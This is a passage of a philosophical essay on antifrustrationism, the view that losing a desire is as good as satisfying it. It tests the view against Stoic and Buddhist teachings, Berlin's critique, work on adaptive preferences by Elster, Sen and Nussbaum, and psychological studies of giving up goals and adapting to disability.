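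Epictetus also says it is better to die of hunger without distress and fear than to live upset amid plenty. He would presumably let Ben eat, but he would deny that starving could make Ben's life bad. This view is much further from common sense than Epicurus's. Nicholas White, who translated the *Handbook*, explains in a note that the Stoics thought the universe as a whole was perfect and that nothing in it could be bad in relation to its overall design. Someone who believes this has a good reason to welcome whatever happens. Without that belief, a person can follow Epictetus's advice only as a technique for avoiding disappointment.

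### The Buddha's first discourse

According to Buddhist tradition, the Buddha gave his first discourse after his awakening to five monks in a deer park near Varanasi. In *Setting the Wheel of Dhamma in Motion*, a translation of the discourse, he warns them against two extremes, devotion to sensual pleasure and to hurting oneself. He recommends a middle way and explains it through four truths.

The first of the four concerns *dukkha*, which this translator renders as "stress" and the bilingual *Dhammacakkapavattana Sutta* (2022) renders as "suffering". The Buddha's examples include birth, ageing, death, sorrow, separation from what one loves, and not getting what one wants, so frustration is only one of several kinds of suffering. He then says that suffering originates in craving (*taṇhā*) for sensual pleasure, for existence and for non-existence, and that it ceases when craving fades away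 completely. The eightfold path leads to this through right view, resolve, speech, action, livelihood, effort, mindfulness and concentration.

On Fehige's antifrustrationism, no one can score better than a person who never existed. But a Buddhist who responded to this by longing not to exist would have acquired another craving, which the Buddha also tells the monks to let go of.

Following an eightfold path also takes effort, and people rarely make an effort without wanting something. Buddhists often explain this by contrasting *taṇhā*, the craving that their teaching says to abandon, with *chanda*, a broader word for desire. *Chanda* can be wholesome, as when a monk wants to train his mind. But the two words don't neatly separate good desires from bad ones. The Pali text of *Saṁyutta Nikāya 51.15* uses *chanda* both for the desire that monks are trying to give up and for the desire that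 helps them do it.

### Wanting to stop wanting

That text, translated as *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, records a conversation between Ānanda, one of the Buddha's disciples, and a brahman called Uṇṇābha. Uṇṇābha asks what the aim of the holy life is, and Ānanda answers that it is to abandon desire. When Uṇṇābha asks how monks do this, Ānanda describes a practice that involves developing concentration founded on desire, and then on persistence, intent and discrimination. Uṇṇābha objects that the path must be endless, because nobody could abandon desire by means of desire.

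He doesn't spell out the objection, but it is easy to reconstruct. To get rid of my desires, I need a desire to be rid of them. I then have to get rid of that desire too, which takes another, and so on forever.

Ānanda replies by asking whether Uṇṇābha had wanted to come to the monastery that morning, and whether that desire subsided when he arrived. Uṇṇābha agrees that it did. Ānanda says that, in the same way, an arahant (someone who has reached full liberation) once wanted to become an arahant, and that desire subsided when he became one. Uṇṇābha is convinced and asks to be accepted as a lay follower.

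The reply answers the regress objection, because a desire to be free of desire ends when it is fulfilled and so needs no further desire to remove it. But the comparison with the walk doesn't show that anyone can reach the goal. Uṇṇābha's desire to visit the monastery ended when he got there, but he presumably went on to desire other things. The claim that an arahant forms no new cravings depends on the rest of the Buddha's teaching about where craving comes from and how the path uproots it.

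Ānanda's reply also depends on satisfying a desire. The monk's wish for liberation ends because he becomes liberated. He could end it much faster by losing interest and going home. Judging by that wish alone, antifrustrationists would have to rate the two outcomes equally, but no Buddhist teacher would. The monk who goes home keeps all his other cravings, and an antifrustrationist can count those against him. But Buddhists plainly want people to fulfil the wish for liberation.

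The example of the walk to the monastery suggests an argument for antifrustrationism. If every desire ended as soon as a person got what she wanted, nobody would have a satisfied desire for longer than a moment. Having a satisfied desire would then be practically the same as having no desire, so it would be natural to value the two equally. This reasoning fits errands quite well, but it doesn't fit Maria, who can own her house by the sea and go on wanting it for thirty years, and who would be upset if someone took it away.

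Wanting to stop wanting adds frustration for as long as it goes unsatisfied, even if it leads to no regress. Suppose a woman has frustrations with a total strength of 10 and twenty years to live. If she does nothing, her antifrustrationist score is −200. Suppose instead that she takes up a discipline and wants, with strength 4, to be free of her frustrations. If she succeeds after five years, her score is 5 × −14 = −70. If she never succeeds and never stops trying, it is 20 × −14 = −280. On these invented numbers, trying is worthwhile if her chance of success is above 80/210, or about 38 percent. The calculation leaves out everything else the discipline might do for her, and whether people who let go of their aims feel better is a question for psychologists. But an antifrustrationist can't recommend the attempt to everyone, and has to discourage people who are likely to fail and keep wanting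 to succeed.

### How far the traditions agree with antifrustrationism

Fehige remarked that these teachings resemble his view but differ from it in important ways. The table compares them on who changes the desires, which desires are changed, how, and why.

| | Who | How | Which desires | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epicurus | The person, with help from friends | Reasoning away false beliefs | Mainly empty ones | Freedom from pain and fear, as the highest pleasure |
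| Stoics | The person | Correcting judgements of value | Desires for what is not up to us | Virtue, with the freedom and calm it brings |
| Buddhist discourses | The practitioner, after instruction | The eightfold path | Craving | Liberation from suffering and rebirth |
| Antifrustrationism | Anyone | Anything that works | Any unmet desire | Less frustration |

Epicurus, Epictetus and the Buddha aim to remove different desires from those an antifrustrationist would target. If a billionaire loves money and has all he wants, his desire scores 0, and an antifrustrationist has no reason to remove it except that he might lose his fortune or want more. All three teachers would tell him to work on it anyway. Epictetus, for instance, would say that he is wrong about what is good even if he never loses his money. Antifrustrationists would be content to see an unmet desire to become wise removed, other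 things being equal, whereas all three teachers would try to strengthen it in their students.

Followers of these traditions also care how a desire disappears. Suppose a pill could remove the billionaire's love of money and change nothing else about him. According to antifrustrationism, this would be as good as losing it through years of philosophy. A Stoic would object that the pill had taught him nothing. If he still judged money to be good, he would still be mistaken, and if the pill changed that judgement, he would hold the new one for no reason. Buddhists could object that he had not developed right view. Epicurus would find it harder to refuse the pill, because he valued reasoning largely for the peace of mind it produces. He did think it better to be "rationally unfortunate than irrationally fortunate", but a pill that reliably removed fear and empty desire would give him most of what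 he wanted from philosophy.

These teachings don't rule out changing other people's desires as clearly as one might expect. Epicurus advised Idomeneus to subtract from Pythocles's desires. But the methods Epicurus describes are argument and practice, alone or with a like-minded friend, and Pythocles could reject an argument. Epictetus leaves less room for outside help, since he thinks our desires are our own doing. An antifrustrationist who wanted to allow desire removal only by persuasion would have to appeal to side effects or to the frustration of other preferences, because the basic scoring is the same whether a desire is removed by persuasion or by a drug in the water supply.

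The patient who has lost every desire through depression shows why the aims matter too. By the antifrustrationist measure she couldn't be better off, because she has no desires left to frustrate. Stoics can say that she still lacks the only good, because she hasn't acquired virtue by ceasing to care about anything. Buddhists can say that she hasn't followed the path or understood the origin of suffering, whereas an arahant has "done the task". Epicureans can't answer so easily. If she feels dread or misery, she is far from their goal, but if she feels nothing at all, they have to explain why her condition isn't the painless state they recommend. They would probably say that she lacks the pleasure of being well, but the Cyrenaics denied that freedom from pain is a pleasure.

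### Berlin's inner citadel

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that this way of dealing with frustration rested on a confusion about freedom. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he described people who respond to a hostile world by retreating to an "inner citadel". They give up whatever desires a tyrant or bad luck could frustrate, and call themselves free because nothing stands in their way. Berlin compared this to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off. He thought self-denial might bring serenity or strength but did not give anyone more liberty. If people became free by wanting only what they could get, he argued, a tyrant could liberate his subjects by conditioning them to want only what he allowed.

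The objection is about freedom, so it doesn't directly refute antifrustrationism. Someone could agree with Berlin that a contented prisoner isn't free and still hold that he is as well off as a man who wanted to leave and was let out. But many people think freedom is part of a good life. The comparison with the leg also suggests that losing a desire can be a loss, which antifrustrationists deny.

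Epictetus would reply that Berlin was wrong about who the master is. The *Handbook* says that our master is anyone who can give us or take from us the things we care about, so a person who hopes to be free should not want or avoid anything that is up to other people. A courtier who longs for promotion has to flatter the emperor, however many other options he has. If he stops caring about promotion, the emperor loses that power over him. This makes the courtier more independent in a way that Berlin's account of freedom as the absence of interference doesn't capture very well.

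The Stoic can also reply that the desire he gives up was harmful to begin with. He thinks that military rank was never a good, and he would think so even if the emperor offered him an army, so he is not devaluing rank because he failed to attain it.

This part of the reply depends on the Stoic theory of value. If health, company and political rights are real goods, a person who trains herself not to want them has become worse at recognizing what is good for her. Epictetus also gives Berlin some support, because he often argues from the risk of failure. He tells students that they can be invincible if they never enter a contest in which victory is not up to them, and this does sound like giving up on prizes because one might not win them. Before recommending this, a Stoic would need to show that the prizes are not worth wanting.

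Slavery is the hardest case for the reply. When a slave boy doesn't come when called, Epictetus advises the owner not to let his peace of mind depend on the boy. By the same reasoning, a slave who wanted nothing that his owner controlled would have no master, although the owner could still sell him. Epictetus, who had been a slave himself, could say that such a slave had the freedom that matters most. Berlin could answer that the slave's calm, though admirable, did not end his slavery.

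The Stoic slave has at least examined his desires and changed them himself. Berlin's tyrant changes his subjects' desires for them, so they may want as little as a Stoic does without ever having asked whether the things they gave up were good. The social theorist Jon Elster later made the deliberate shaping of one's own desires an important part of his account of which changes of desire are autonomous.

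## The objection from adaptive preferences

An adaptive preference is one that has formed or shifted to fit a person's limited options. Such preferences are a problem for antifrustrationism because deprived people often learn to want little. If less frustration is all that matters, these people have no complaint once they have adapted. Few people can accept this, or the further implication that a government could do as much for the poor by teaching them to want less as by giving them clean water and schools.

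Every theory that measures welfare by preferences faces some version of the objection. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood describes a man who can't get what he really wants and adapts his desires until he is getting everything he wants. His situation still seems unfortunate, and Heathwood grants that the desire theory may be unable to explain why. The objection is more awkward for antifrustrationists than for most, since they hold that losing a desire is as good for a person as satisfying it.

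### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour grapes*, Elster (1982) asks why people's wants should be the criterion of justice if a process that pre-empts their choice may have shaped those wants. His example is the fable of the fox who can't reach a bunch of grapes and declares them sour. A utilitarian, he writes, would find "no welfare loss if the fox were excluded from consumption of the grapes", since the fox thinks they are sour anyway. But the fox thinks so because he is convinced he will never eat them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping the grapes from him.

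The fable leaves open what changes in the fox. As people usually tell it, he comes to believe falsely that the grapes are sour. If he still wants sweet grapes, his desire is frustrated whether he knows it or not, and antifrustrationists can say that he is as badly off as before. But he might instead lose his taste for grapes, or come to want never to eat them, without being mistaken about what they are like. Antifrustrationists have to say that either change is as good for him as eating the grapes.

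In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster describes adaptation as a causal process that people don't choose and rarely notice. Wanting something out of reach is uncomfortable, and people tend to reduce the discomfort by thinking less of the thing. Character planning, by contrast, means deliberately shaping one's own desires, as Stoics and Buddhists did. In one of Elster's examples, a man fails to get a promotion. He may tell himself that his superiors are afraid of his ability, which is a false belief about his situation. He may come to feel that the top job isn't worth having, which is sour grapes. Or he may set out to build a life around the free time his humbler job allows, which is character planning. Elster thought that character planning was compatible with autonomy and that adaptation was not.

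Antifrustrationists rate sour grapes and deliberately training oneself out of a desire as equally good, as they do any other way of losing a desire. Sour grapes may even be the better method, since it doesn't take years of effort.

A hidden process may be worse than an open one because people can't decide for themselves whether to accept an influence they are unaware of. If the man realized that he despised the top job only because he had failed to get it, he might want it again, or he might find better reasons to keep despising it. Either way, the preference would be more his own.

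Adaptation also differs from manipulation, in which someone shapes another person's desires for the manipulator's own ends. A landlord gains if his tenants accept their lot, but Elster warned against inferring from this that he made them accept it, since people can talk themselves into resignation. Heathwood mentions another sort of manipulation, in which subliminal advertising makes us want a silly gadget, and asks whether getting it benefits us. Antifrustrationists can answer that it does us no more good than the red tree did Kate, but they have no similar answer when the manipulator removes a desire.

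Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from others by what happens when people have more options. Someone who has tried both the city and the country and prefers the country has learned from experience, and her preference should survive a change in where she is able to live. An adaptive preference for the country may well reverse once the city becomes an option. Elster also proposed that if a person wants to do something and is free both to do it and not to do it, necessity can't have shaped the want. In his view, this rules out adaptation but not other disreputable origins.

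The test works well for the fox, who would presumably find the grapes sweet if he could reach them. It works less well when the adaptation is deeply ingrained. A woman who has spent forty years learning not to want an education may turn one down when a school opens, but the lack of a school may still have shaped her preference. Many healthy preferences also change when new options appear, as when someone who is happy in her job sees a better one advertised.

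Having more options can also make people more frustrated. Elster discusses the Industrial Revolution, which may have raised people's aspirations faster than their means. Suppose a villager wants only what her village provides, so she has no unmet desires. A town grows up nearby and her income doubles, but she now wants things she still can't afford, with a total strength of, say, 5. Antifrustrationism puts her at 0 before the change and −5 after it, so it implies that she is worse off. Elster thought utilitarians were liable to draw the same conclusion, and that it was a mistake because contentment like hers only reflected how few options she had.

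### Women who didn't complain

The economist Amartya Sen applied this kind of argument to poverty. In 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, a public health institute asked widows and widowers near Calcutta about their health. Nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 percent of the widows did, although Indian widows were generally more deprived. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect so little that poor health seemed normal to them. He concluded that governments should measure well-being by people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, rather than by how satisfied they are or what they want.

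The survey is weaker evidence about desires than about complaints. A widow who tells an official that she is well may still want her cough to stop but think it improper to mention it. If so, her desire is unmet and an antifrustrationist can count it. Sen's figures show the danger of relying on what people say about their own condition, but they don't show how many of the widows had stopped wanting to be healthy.

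The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described several Indian women in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She found the beatings painful but saw them as part of a woman's lot. Jayamma did heavy work at a brick kiln for less pay than the men, and didn't protest because she thought that was just how things were. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, women without enough food or reliable clean water showed no anger about it until a government programme got them talking about their situation.

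Vasanti's case poses little problem for antifrustrationists. She disliked the beatings, so she had a strong unmet desire the whole time. She didn't believe she was entitled to anything better, but resigning oneself to pain is different from not minding it. Jayamma may have wanted higher pay and thought it pointless to ask. The women in Andhra Pradesh are a harder case. No doubt they often wanted not to be thirsty or ill, but if some of them had never thought of clean running water as something to want, they had no desire for it that its absence could frustrate.

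Nussbaum points out that such women also differ from the fox, who wanted the grapes before he despised them. This difference affects the antifrustrationist scoring. Suppose a girl longs to go to school, with strength 5, from the age of six until she gives up at twelve. That desire alone lowers her lifetime score by 30 points, so antifrustrationists can say that exclusion from school harmed her even though she no longer minds. If her parents had brought her up never to think of school, she would have lost none of those points. On this scoring, a more thorough deprivation therefore appears to do less harm.

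Nussbaum objects only to some adaptation. She accepts that growing up involves giving up ambitions such as being the best opera singer in the world, and she would presumably accept Zinke's advice to the tone-deaf pop star. Whether she objects depends on what people stop wanting. She defends a list of central capabilities, including health, bodily integrity and the use of one's mind, that everyone ought to have whether or not they want them. People may then decline to use a capability, as someone who has plenty of food may choose to fast.

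Defenders of the desire theory have a serious objection to lists of this kind. Heathwood quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's principle that what is valuable for a person must connect with what she would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if she were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that we can benefit a woman by giving her things that will never appeal to her.

Railton's proviso suggests the compromise of counting the desires a deprived woman would have if she fully understood her options. Heathwood describes a difficulty that James Griffin raised. Griffin might love caviar if he fully appreciated it, but he hasn't acquired the taste, so serving him some now wouldn't benefit him. Similarly, a woman who can't read may gain nothing from novels she would want if she were better informed. We might ask instead what her informed self would want for her as she is.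 But that informed self might feel only contempt for her ignorance and wish her ill. Stipulating that the informed self wants only what is good for her would make this definition of her good circular.

The compromise would also deprive antifrustrationists of their favourite remedy, desire removal. Maria might stop wanting the house by the sea but still be disposed to want it again if she were fully informed. If informed desires are the ones that count, her frustration would continue. Desire removal would then work only on desires that better information would have removed anyway.

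### Which adaptations call for intervention

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader asks which preferences should prompt an aid worker to act. She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that hinder flourishing, and the person would probably change it after examining it and living in better conditions.

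Suppose a woman eats last and least in her family. She may believe that women need less food than men, in which case Khader's conditions probably apply. Or she may know that she is underfed and give her share to her children because there isn't enough for everyone. She is then making a reasonable choice between bad options, and lessons in self-respect would be an insult because she needs more food. Khader thinks outsiders often misread such trade-offs as signs of a damaged sense of self-worth.

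Even when a preference meets all her conditions, Khader doesn't think outsiders may simply override it. She thinks they should talk to the woman, find out what the preference does for her, and look for changes she can help choose. An antifrustrationist could accept nearly all of this as advice, since overriding a preference frustrates it and outsiders often misjudge what people want. But Khader's account depends on an idea of basic flourishing that doesn't vary with a person's desires, and antifrustrationists don't accept that idea.

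Khader's third condition also resembles Elster's test for whether a preference is autonomous, but she uses it to get some assurance that the woman herself would come to favour the change, so that the aid worker isn't just imposing her own idea of a good life.

### In defence of adaptation

Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many preferences that other philosophers had dismissed as sour grapes were fully rational and worth pursuing. He starts from the presumption that a person has some reason to pursue what she prefers, and argues that adaptation alone does not overturn this presumption. In his view, whether a particular adaptive preference is a good one depends on the person's own appraisal of it. If the man who missed the promotion reflects on why he now prefers a quiet job and still endorses the preference, he can rationally pursue it.

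Bruckner admits that reflective endorsement needs more explanation. A person might reflect on circular preferences and endorse them, so the reflection must meet some standard, but requiring full information about all the alternatives would be too demanding. Nussbaum's cases suggest another difficulty. The conditions that shaped a woman's preferences have probably also shaped the standards she would use to judge them. If everyone she respects thinks that girls shouldn't read, she may reflect for a long time and still agree with them.

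Another objection is that a talented person who sets herself very low aims to avoid frustration is wasting her life, even if she approves of the policy. Bruckner resists this objection, and antifrustrationists must too, because they think her low aims make her worse off only if they frustrate something else she wants.

Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, "it cannot be because they are adaptive". On this view, philosophers who revise their theories of welfare or justice to deal with adaptation are responding to the wrong feature of the examples. Dorsey takes no position on whether the examples are problematic.

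Two cases support him. A man who grows up in a port may come to love sailing because there is little else to do. His preference is as much an adaptation to limited options as anyone's, but no one would want to cure him of it. A rich woman who has had every opportunity might, for no discoverable reason, want to be weak from hunger. A lack of options didn't produce this wish, but it is at least as worrying as the resignation of the women in Andhra Pradesh.

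Elster could answer that he was concerned with autonomy, and that the sailor would pass his test if he kept sailing after the town got a cinema. But if the sailor gave up sailing for films, we would hardly conclude that his years at sea had been bad for him. This case favours Dorsey, at least if the question is about a person's welfare and not about whether her wants should settle what society owes her.

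*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies to Dorsey differently. It accepts that only some adaptive preferences are problematic and traces the problem to an error in reasoning, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind their new preference. For example, a man might once have called a job "interesting" if it taught him something. After years without such a job, he calls his present one interesting because the hours are short, and believes he is applying the same standard. This would explain why the sailor seems blameless, since he needn't have changed the meaning of any of his reasons. But this account fits people who have talked themselves out of a desire much better than it fits a girl whose parents brought her up never to think about school, because she has no earlier standard to distort.

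### Good in itself, bad overall

Desire theorists can also accept a deprived person's preferences as they are and look at what satisfying them leads to. Heathwood imagines that he craves a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He thinks satisfying the desire would be good for him in itself but bad for him overall, because it would frustrate many of his other desires, such as his desires not to feel sick and to go on a hike. This reply has the advantage of not requiring a guess about what he would want if he knew about the allergy.

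The same reasoning can apply to desires that a deprived upbringing has left poorly developed. Suppose a woman wants little beyond keeping house for her husband. Getting what she wants may be good for her in itself, but she may still be much worse off than she would have been with an education, friends of her own and the desires that come with them.

But antifrustrationists can't easily make this comparison. Suppose her actual life contains satisfied desires with a total strength of 6 and no frustrated ones, while the life she missed would have contained satisfied desires with a total strength of 30 and frustrated ones with a total strength of 10. On the symmetric view, her actual life scores 6 and the other life scores 20, so she has lost a great deal. On antifrustrationism, they score 0 and −10, so she is better off with her actual life.

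The symmetric view gets the more plausible result here, but only because her present desires are weak. If her upbringing had made her want her place in the household with strength 25, the symmetric view would also rank her actual life above the one she missed. Antifrustrationists therefore have trouble with anyone whom deprivation has made content, while symmetric theorists have trouble only when it has made people enthusiastic.

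### Mara

Fehige and Wessels answer the objection with the case of Mara, who has come to desire not to learn to read. She also desires food, health, security and enjoyment, and being able to read would help her get all of these. A desire theorist can therefore conclude, contrary to what critics expect, that literacy would benefit her despite her desire to avoid it.

The reply is easy to express in antifrustrationist terms. Suppose Mara can't read the instructions on her medicine or check what she signs, and these and similar problems frustrate desires with a total strength of 14. Learning to read would reduce that total to 4, but it would also frustrate her wish not to learn, which has a strength of 3.

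| What happens | Other unmet desires | Wish not to learn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara stays illiterate | −14 | 0 | −14 |
| She learns against her wishes | −4 | −3 | −7 |
| She loses the wish and then learns | −4 | 0 | −4 |

The best outcome for Mara is that somebody talks her out of her reluctance and then teaches her to read, which is also what most people would recommend. The reply doesn't depend on a list of things that are good for everyone, or on how Mara came by her wish. She would benefit just as much if nobody had ever oppressed her and she simply didn't want to learn to read. Like Dorsey's reply, Fehige and Wessels's doesn't treat adaptation itself as the problem.

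Their reply does make the value of literacy depend on how useful it is to Mara. Suppose she marries into a rich family, where servants read everything to her and she is well fed, healthy, safe and amused. If reading for herself would serve none of her other desires better, an antifrustrationist has to say that learning to read would do her no good, and that she would be 3 points worse off if someone taught her against her will. Some readers may accept this, since she has a comfortable life and doesn't want lessons. Those who don't probably think literacy has value apart from its uses.

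### When her other desires are lower too

The oppression that puts a woman off reading is unlikely to leave the rest of her desires untouched. Someone who has taught Mara that reading isn't for her may also have taught her to expect little food, poor health and no enjoyment. As these other desires weaken, there is less frustration for literacy to relieve. With her wish not to learn still at strength 3, the figures might run as follows:

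| Frustration that literacy would relieve | Net effect of teaching her |
|---|---|
| 10 | +7 |
| 5 | +2 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 0 | −3 |

The more deprivation has lowered her expectations, the less she gains from relief, until teaching her becomes a harm. This is the original objection again, and she no longer has the desires that Fehige and Wessels relied on to answer it.

Antifrustrationists can doubt that anyone's desires ever shrink so far. Hunger and pain are hard to stop minding, as Seneca said of the belly, and a woman who has stopped asking for food may still want it. This reply is convincing for food and most illness, which probably make up a large part of the deprivation that concerned Sen and Nussbaum. It is much less convincing for security or enjoyment, and it doesn't help with education or a vote, because nobody craves these the way a hungry person craves a meal.

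They can also point to Mara's daughters, who may want to go to school and could be helped by having a mother who can read. But as with the depressed patient's family, the benefit goes to someone other than Mara, and if the same customs have lowered the daughters' desires too, the reply also fails for the daughters.

One could also separate what is good for Mara from what others owe her. On this view, her contentment leaves her no worse off, but the people who kept her out of school still violated her rights. Elster's original question was about justice, so this would answer part of it. But anyone who agrees with Fehige and Wessels that morality is only about welfare, and welfare only about preferences, can't accept this view. It also leaves unexplained why keeping her out of school is such a grave wrong if it doesn't make her worse off.

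Changing the details of Mara's case shows where the parties differ. Suppose two women own almost nothing and have the same few desires, all of them satisfied. One gave up a career after years of thought to enter a convent, and could leave tomorrow, while the other has never had the chance to live any other way. Elster would object only to the second woman's situation, because of how her desires came about. Nussbaum would object to it too, but because the second woman lacks capabilities that the nun still has. Antifrustrationists have to say that the two are equally well off, because neither has an unsatisfied desire.

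They can explain some of our unease about the second woman by saying that we suspect she has unmet desires she has never mentioned, and often we would be right. But if she still seems worse off when we are sure that she has none, then a person's welfare must depend on more than how well her circumstances fit her desires.

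## What happens to people who give up or adapt their desires

If losing a desire is better than going on wanting something in vain, people who have given up a goal, adapted to a disability or taken a drug that weakened a craving should be doing fairly well. Psychologists can test this by finding such people and asking them how they are, but can't stipulate, as philosophers can, that someone has lost a desire completely and doesn't miss it.

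No study tests this exactly, because working out someone's antifrustrationist score would require knowing everything she wants, how strongly she wants it and whether she has it. Researchers instead ask about mood, satisfaction with life or the strength of a craving. The answers can differ from the score, as they would for the woman whose brother has died without her knowing. A study can therefore show that people feel better after giving something up without showing that they have stopped wanting it.

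### Letting go and starting again

The psychologist Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues proposed that people who can't reach a goal do better if they let go of it. *Self-Regulatory Responses to Unattainable Goals* summarizes their reasoning that letting go spares a person repeated failures and frees time and energy for something else, as when an injured athlete stops training for a race she can no longer run. In their early studies, people who let go more easily reported better psychological well-being and physical health.

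Wrosch's group treated letting go of a goal (disengagement) and taking up a new one (reengagement) as separate processes, because someone may be good at one and bad at the other. Disengagement roughly corresponds to desire removal, and reengagement to only the first half of desire replacement, because a new goal is not yet satisfied.

In *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025) pooled 1,421 results from 235 studies. They also included flexibility, a general readiness to adjust one's goals to circumstances. The table shows the average correlations with well-being, such as life satisfaction, and with ill-being, such as depression and stress. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

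| | Well-being | Ill-being |
|---|---|---|
| Letting go of goals | −0.03 (−0.09 to 0.04) | −0.12 (−0.17 to −0.07) |
| Taking up new goals | 0.26 (0.20 to 0.32) | −0.21 (−0.25 to −0.17) |
| Flexibility | 0.33 (0.27 to 0.41) | −0.27 (−0.36 to −0.18) |

People who let go of goals report slightly less distress than others, but no more well-being. The correlation with distress is −0.12, which accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation between people. It is stronger for stress (−0.25) and anxiety (−0.21) than for depression (−0.14). People who let go of goals also have slightly more impairment, which covers physical and social problems such as burnout, but this result is based on only 11 estimates and its confidence interval nearly includes zero.

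An antifrustrationist might welcome this pattern, because removing a desire seems to take away something bad without adding anything good. The findings on new goals are harder for her to explain. A new goal is unmet when a person adopts it, so it should add to her frustration until she reaches it, yet people who take up new goals report less distress as well as more well-being. The antifrustrationist can answer, as she did about climbing, that new goals serve older desires, such as the desire to have something worth doing. This fits Riddell and colleagues' finding that people who take up new goals report more purpose in life (0.29). But the symmetric view also counts an unmet goal as bad, so its defenders have to suppose that people reach many of their new goals, or that pursuing them satisfies other desires. Riddell and colleagues cite evidence that a new goal helps most when the person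 makes progress with it.

Some researchers think that letting go of a goal without finding a new one can be harmful. *Letting go or giving up?* cites a finding that people who do this report feeling lonely and empty. Earlier research on taking up new goals is mixed, according to *Regoaling*, a paper about parents whose children are seriously ill. Some studies found that new goals went with greater well-being only in people who had trouble letting go of old ones, and in some cases new goals went with more distress.

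Most of this research can't show that letting go causes anything. Riddell and colleagues report that about two thirds of the studies were neither longitudinal nor experimental. Most results on letting go come from a questionnaire by Wrosch's group that asks people how they generally respond when they have to give up a goal. A cheerful temperament could easily explain some of the correlations. Optimists are more likely to take up new goals (0.41), and they would probably report greater well-being anyway. When Riddell and colleagues looked only at longitudinal and experimental studies, letting go still went with less distress (−0.12) and new goals still went with more well-being (0.29). Even so, they rated the overall evidence low to moderate in quality, because results vary widely between studies and journals may have published positive results more readily.

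People also choose which goals to give up. Riddell and colleagues cite research showing that people find it harder to let go of goals that fit their interests or their sense of themselves, so those who let go may often be those who cared less to begin with. Whether people let go also depends on their alternatives. *You have to let go sometimes* describes an experiment in which optimistic people with a strong sense of mastery sensibly stopped working on unsolvable anagrams sooner if they had another task to turn to. That result doesn't tell us much about giving up on having a child or a career.

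Giving up a goal is different from losing a desire. Maria can stop saving for the house by the sea and still want it as much as ever. Wrosch and others argue that this is bad for people, and that it is also bad to keep pursuing a goal one no longer cares about. Antifrustrationists can agree with both claims, since the first state leaves the frustration in place and the second wastes effort that could satisfy other desires. But a study that counts Maria as having let go because she no longer saves would provide little evidence about the effects of removing desires.

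The research also doesn't settle Tully's objection about depression. People who let go of goals easily are slightly less depressed than others, so the questionnaire can't be measuring anything much like anhedonia. Its questions are about goals that a person has to give up, whereas Tully's depressed patients lose interest in things they could still have.

### Adapting to disability

Disability can put many goals out of reach at once, and early research encouraged the idea that people adapt to it almost completely. Smith (2007) cites surveys in which people with conditions such as paraplegia and Parkinson's disease reported greater well-being than one might expect. But a survey that first reaches people after they become disabled can't show how satisfied they were before.

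Household panel studies can show how far people adapt, because they interview the same people year after year. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas reported on people in German and British panels who had become disabled. On average their life satisfaction fell and recovered little in the following years. In two studies covering a shorter period, Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012) found that people with new disabilities expected to become significantly happier with their lives but reported little improvement. So adaptation to disability is often far from complete, and people going through it tend to overestimate how much they will adapt.

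Whether people adapt may depend partly on whether they expect to recover. In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues studied patients at a Michigan hospital who had just had a colostomy or an ileostomy, operations that bring part of the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. Some patients could hope for a second operation to restore normal bowel function, while for others the change was permanent. Whether the operation can be reversed depends mostly on anatomy, so the two groups had much the same disability but very different prospects.

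The researchers analysed surveys from 71 patients, 41 with reversible and 30 with permanent ostomies, taken one week, one month and six months after they left hospital. For one question, the patients placed their lives on a ladder from 0 (worst possible) to 10 (best possible).

| | One week | Six months | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1–7), permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 | 0.32 |
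| Life satisfaction (1–7), reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 | 0.28 |
| Ladder (0–10), permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 | 0.62 |
| Ladder (0–10), reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 | 0.22 |

The effect size is the change divided by the spread of scores, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The patients with permanent ostomies improved significantly on both measures. The other group's decline was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two trends was. This fits Epictetus's teaching, since the patients who came to feel better were the ones with no hope of a reversal.

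However, the study was small. By six months, 13 patients reported having had the second operation, and the researchers excluded their later scores. Only 14 patients with reversible ostomies and 19 with permanent ones gave usable answers at both one week and six months. The 14 were still waiting for the second operation, and some may have been unhappy because of delays or complications. Smith and colleagues found no difference at the start between patients who stayed in the sample and those who dropped out, but a difference could have developed later. Cancer was also a much more common reason for surgery in the permanent group. The researchers adjusted for this, but such adjustments are less reliable with so few patients.

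Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why hope might make it harder to adapt. Accepting a loss is painful, so people may put it off until they have no alternative. They may not want to put effort into adapting to something that could soon end. They may also compare the present with the better future they hope for.

None of these explanations requires the permanent patients to have stopped wanting normal bowels. Suppose one of them starts with a wish of strength 6 to have her old body back. Six months later she may not want this at all, may want it with strength 2, or may want it just as much but dwell on it less. Any of these changes could make her more satisfied with her life, but under antifrustrationism the wish would score 0, −2 or −6 respectively. The patients do not seem to have simply stopped minding, because symptoms such as leaking bags bothered both groups more as the months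 went by. This increase did not differ between the groups, even though the permanent patients became happier with their lives as a whole.

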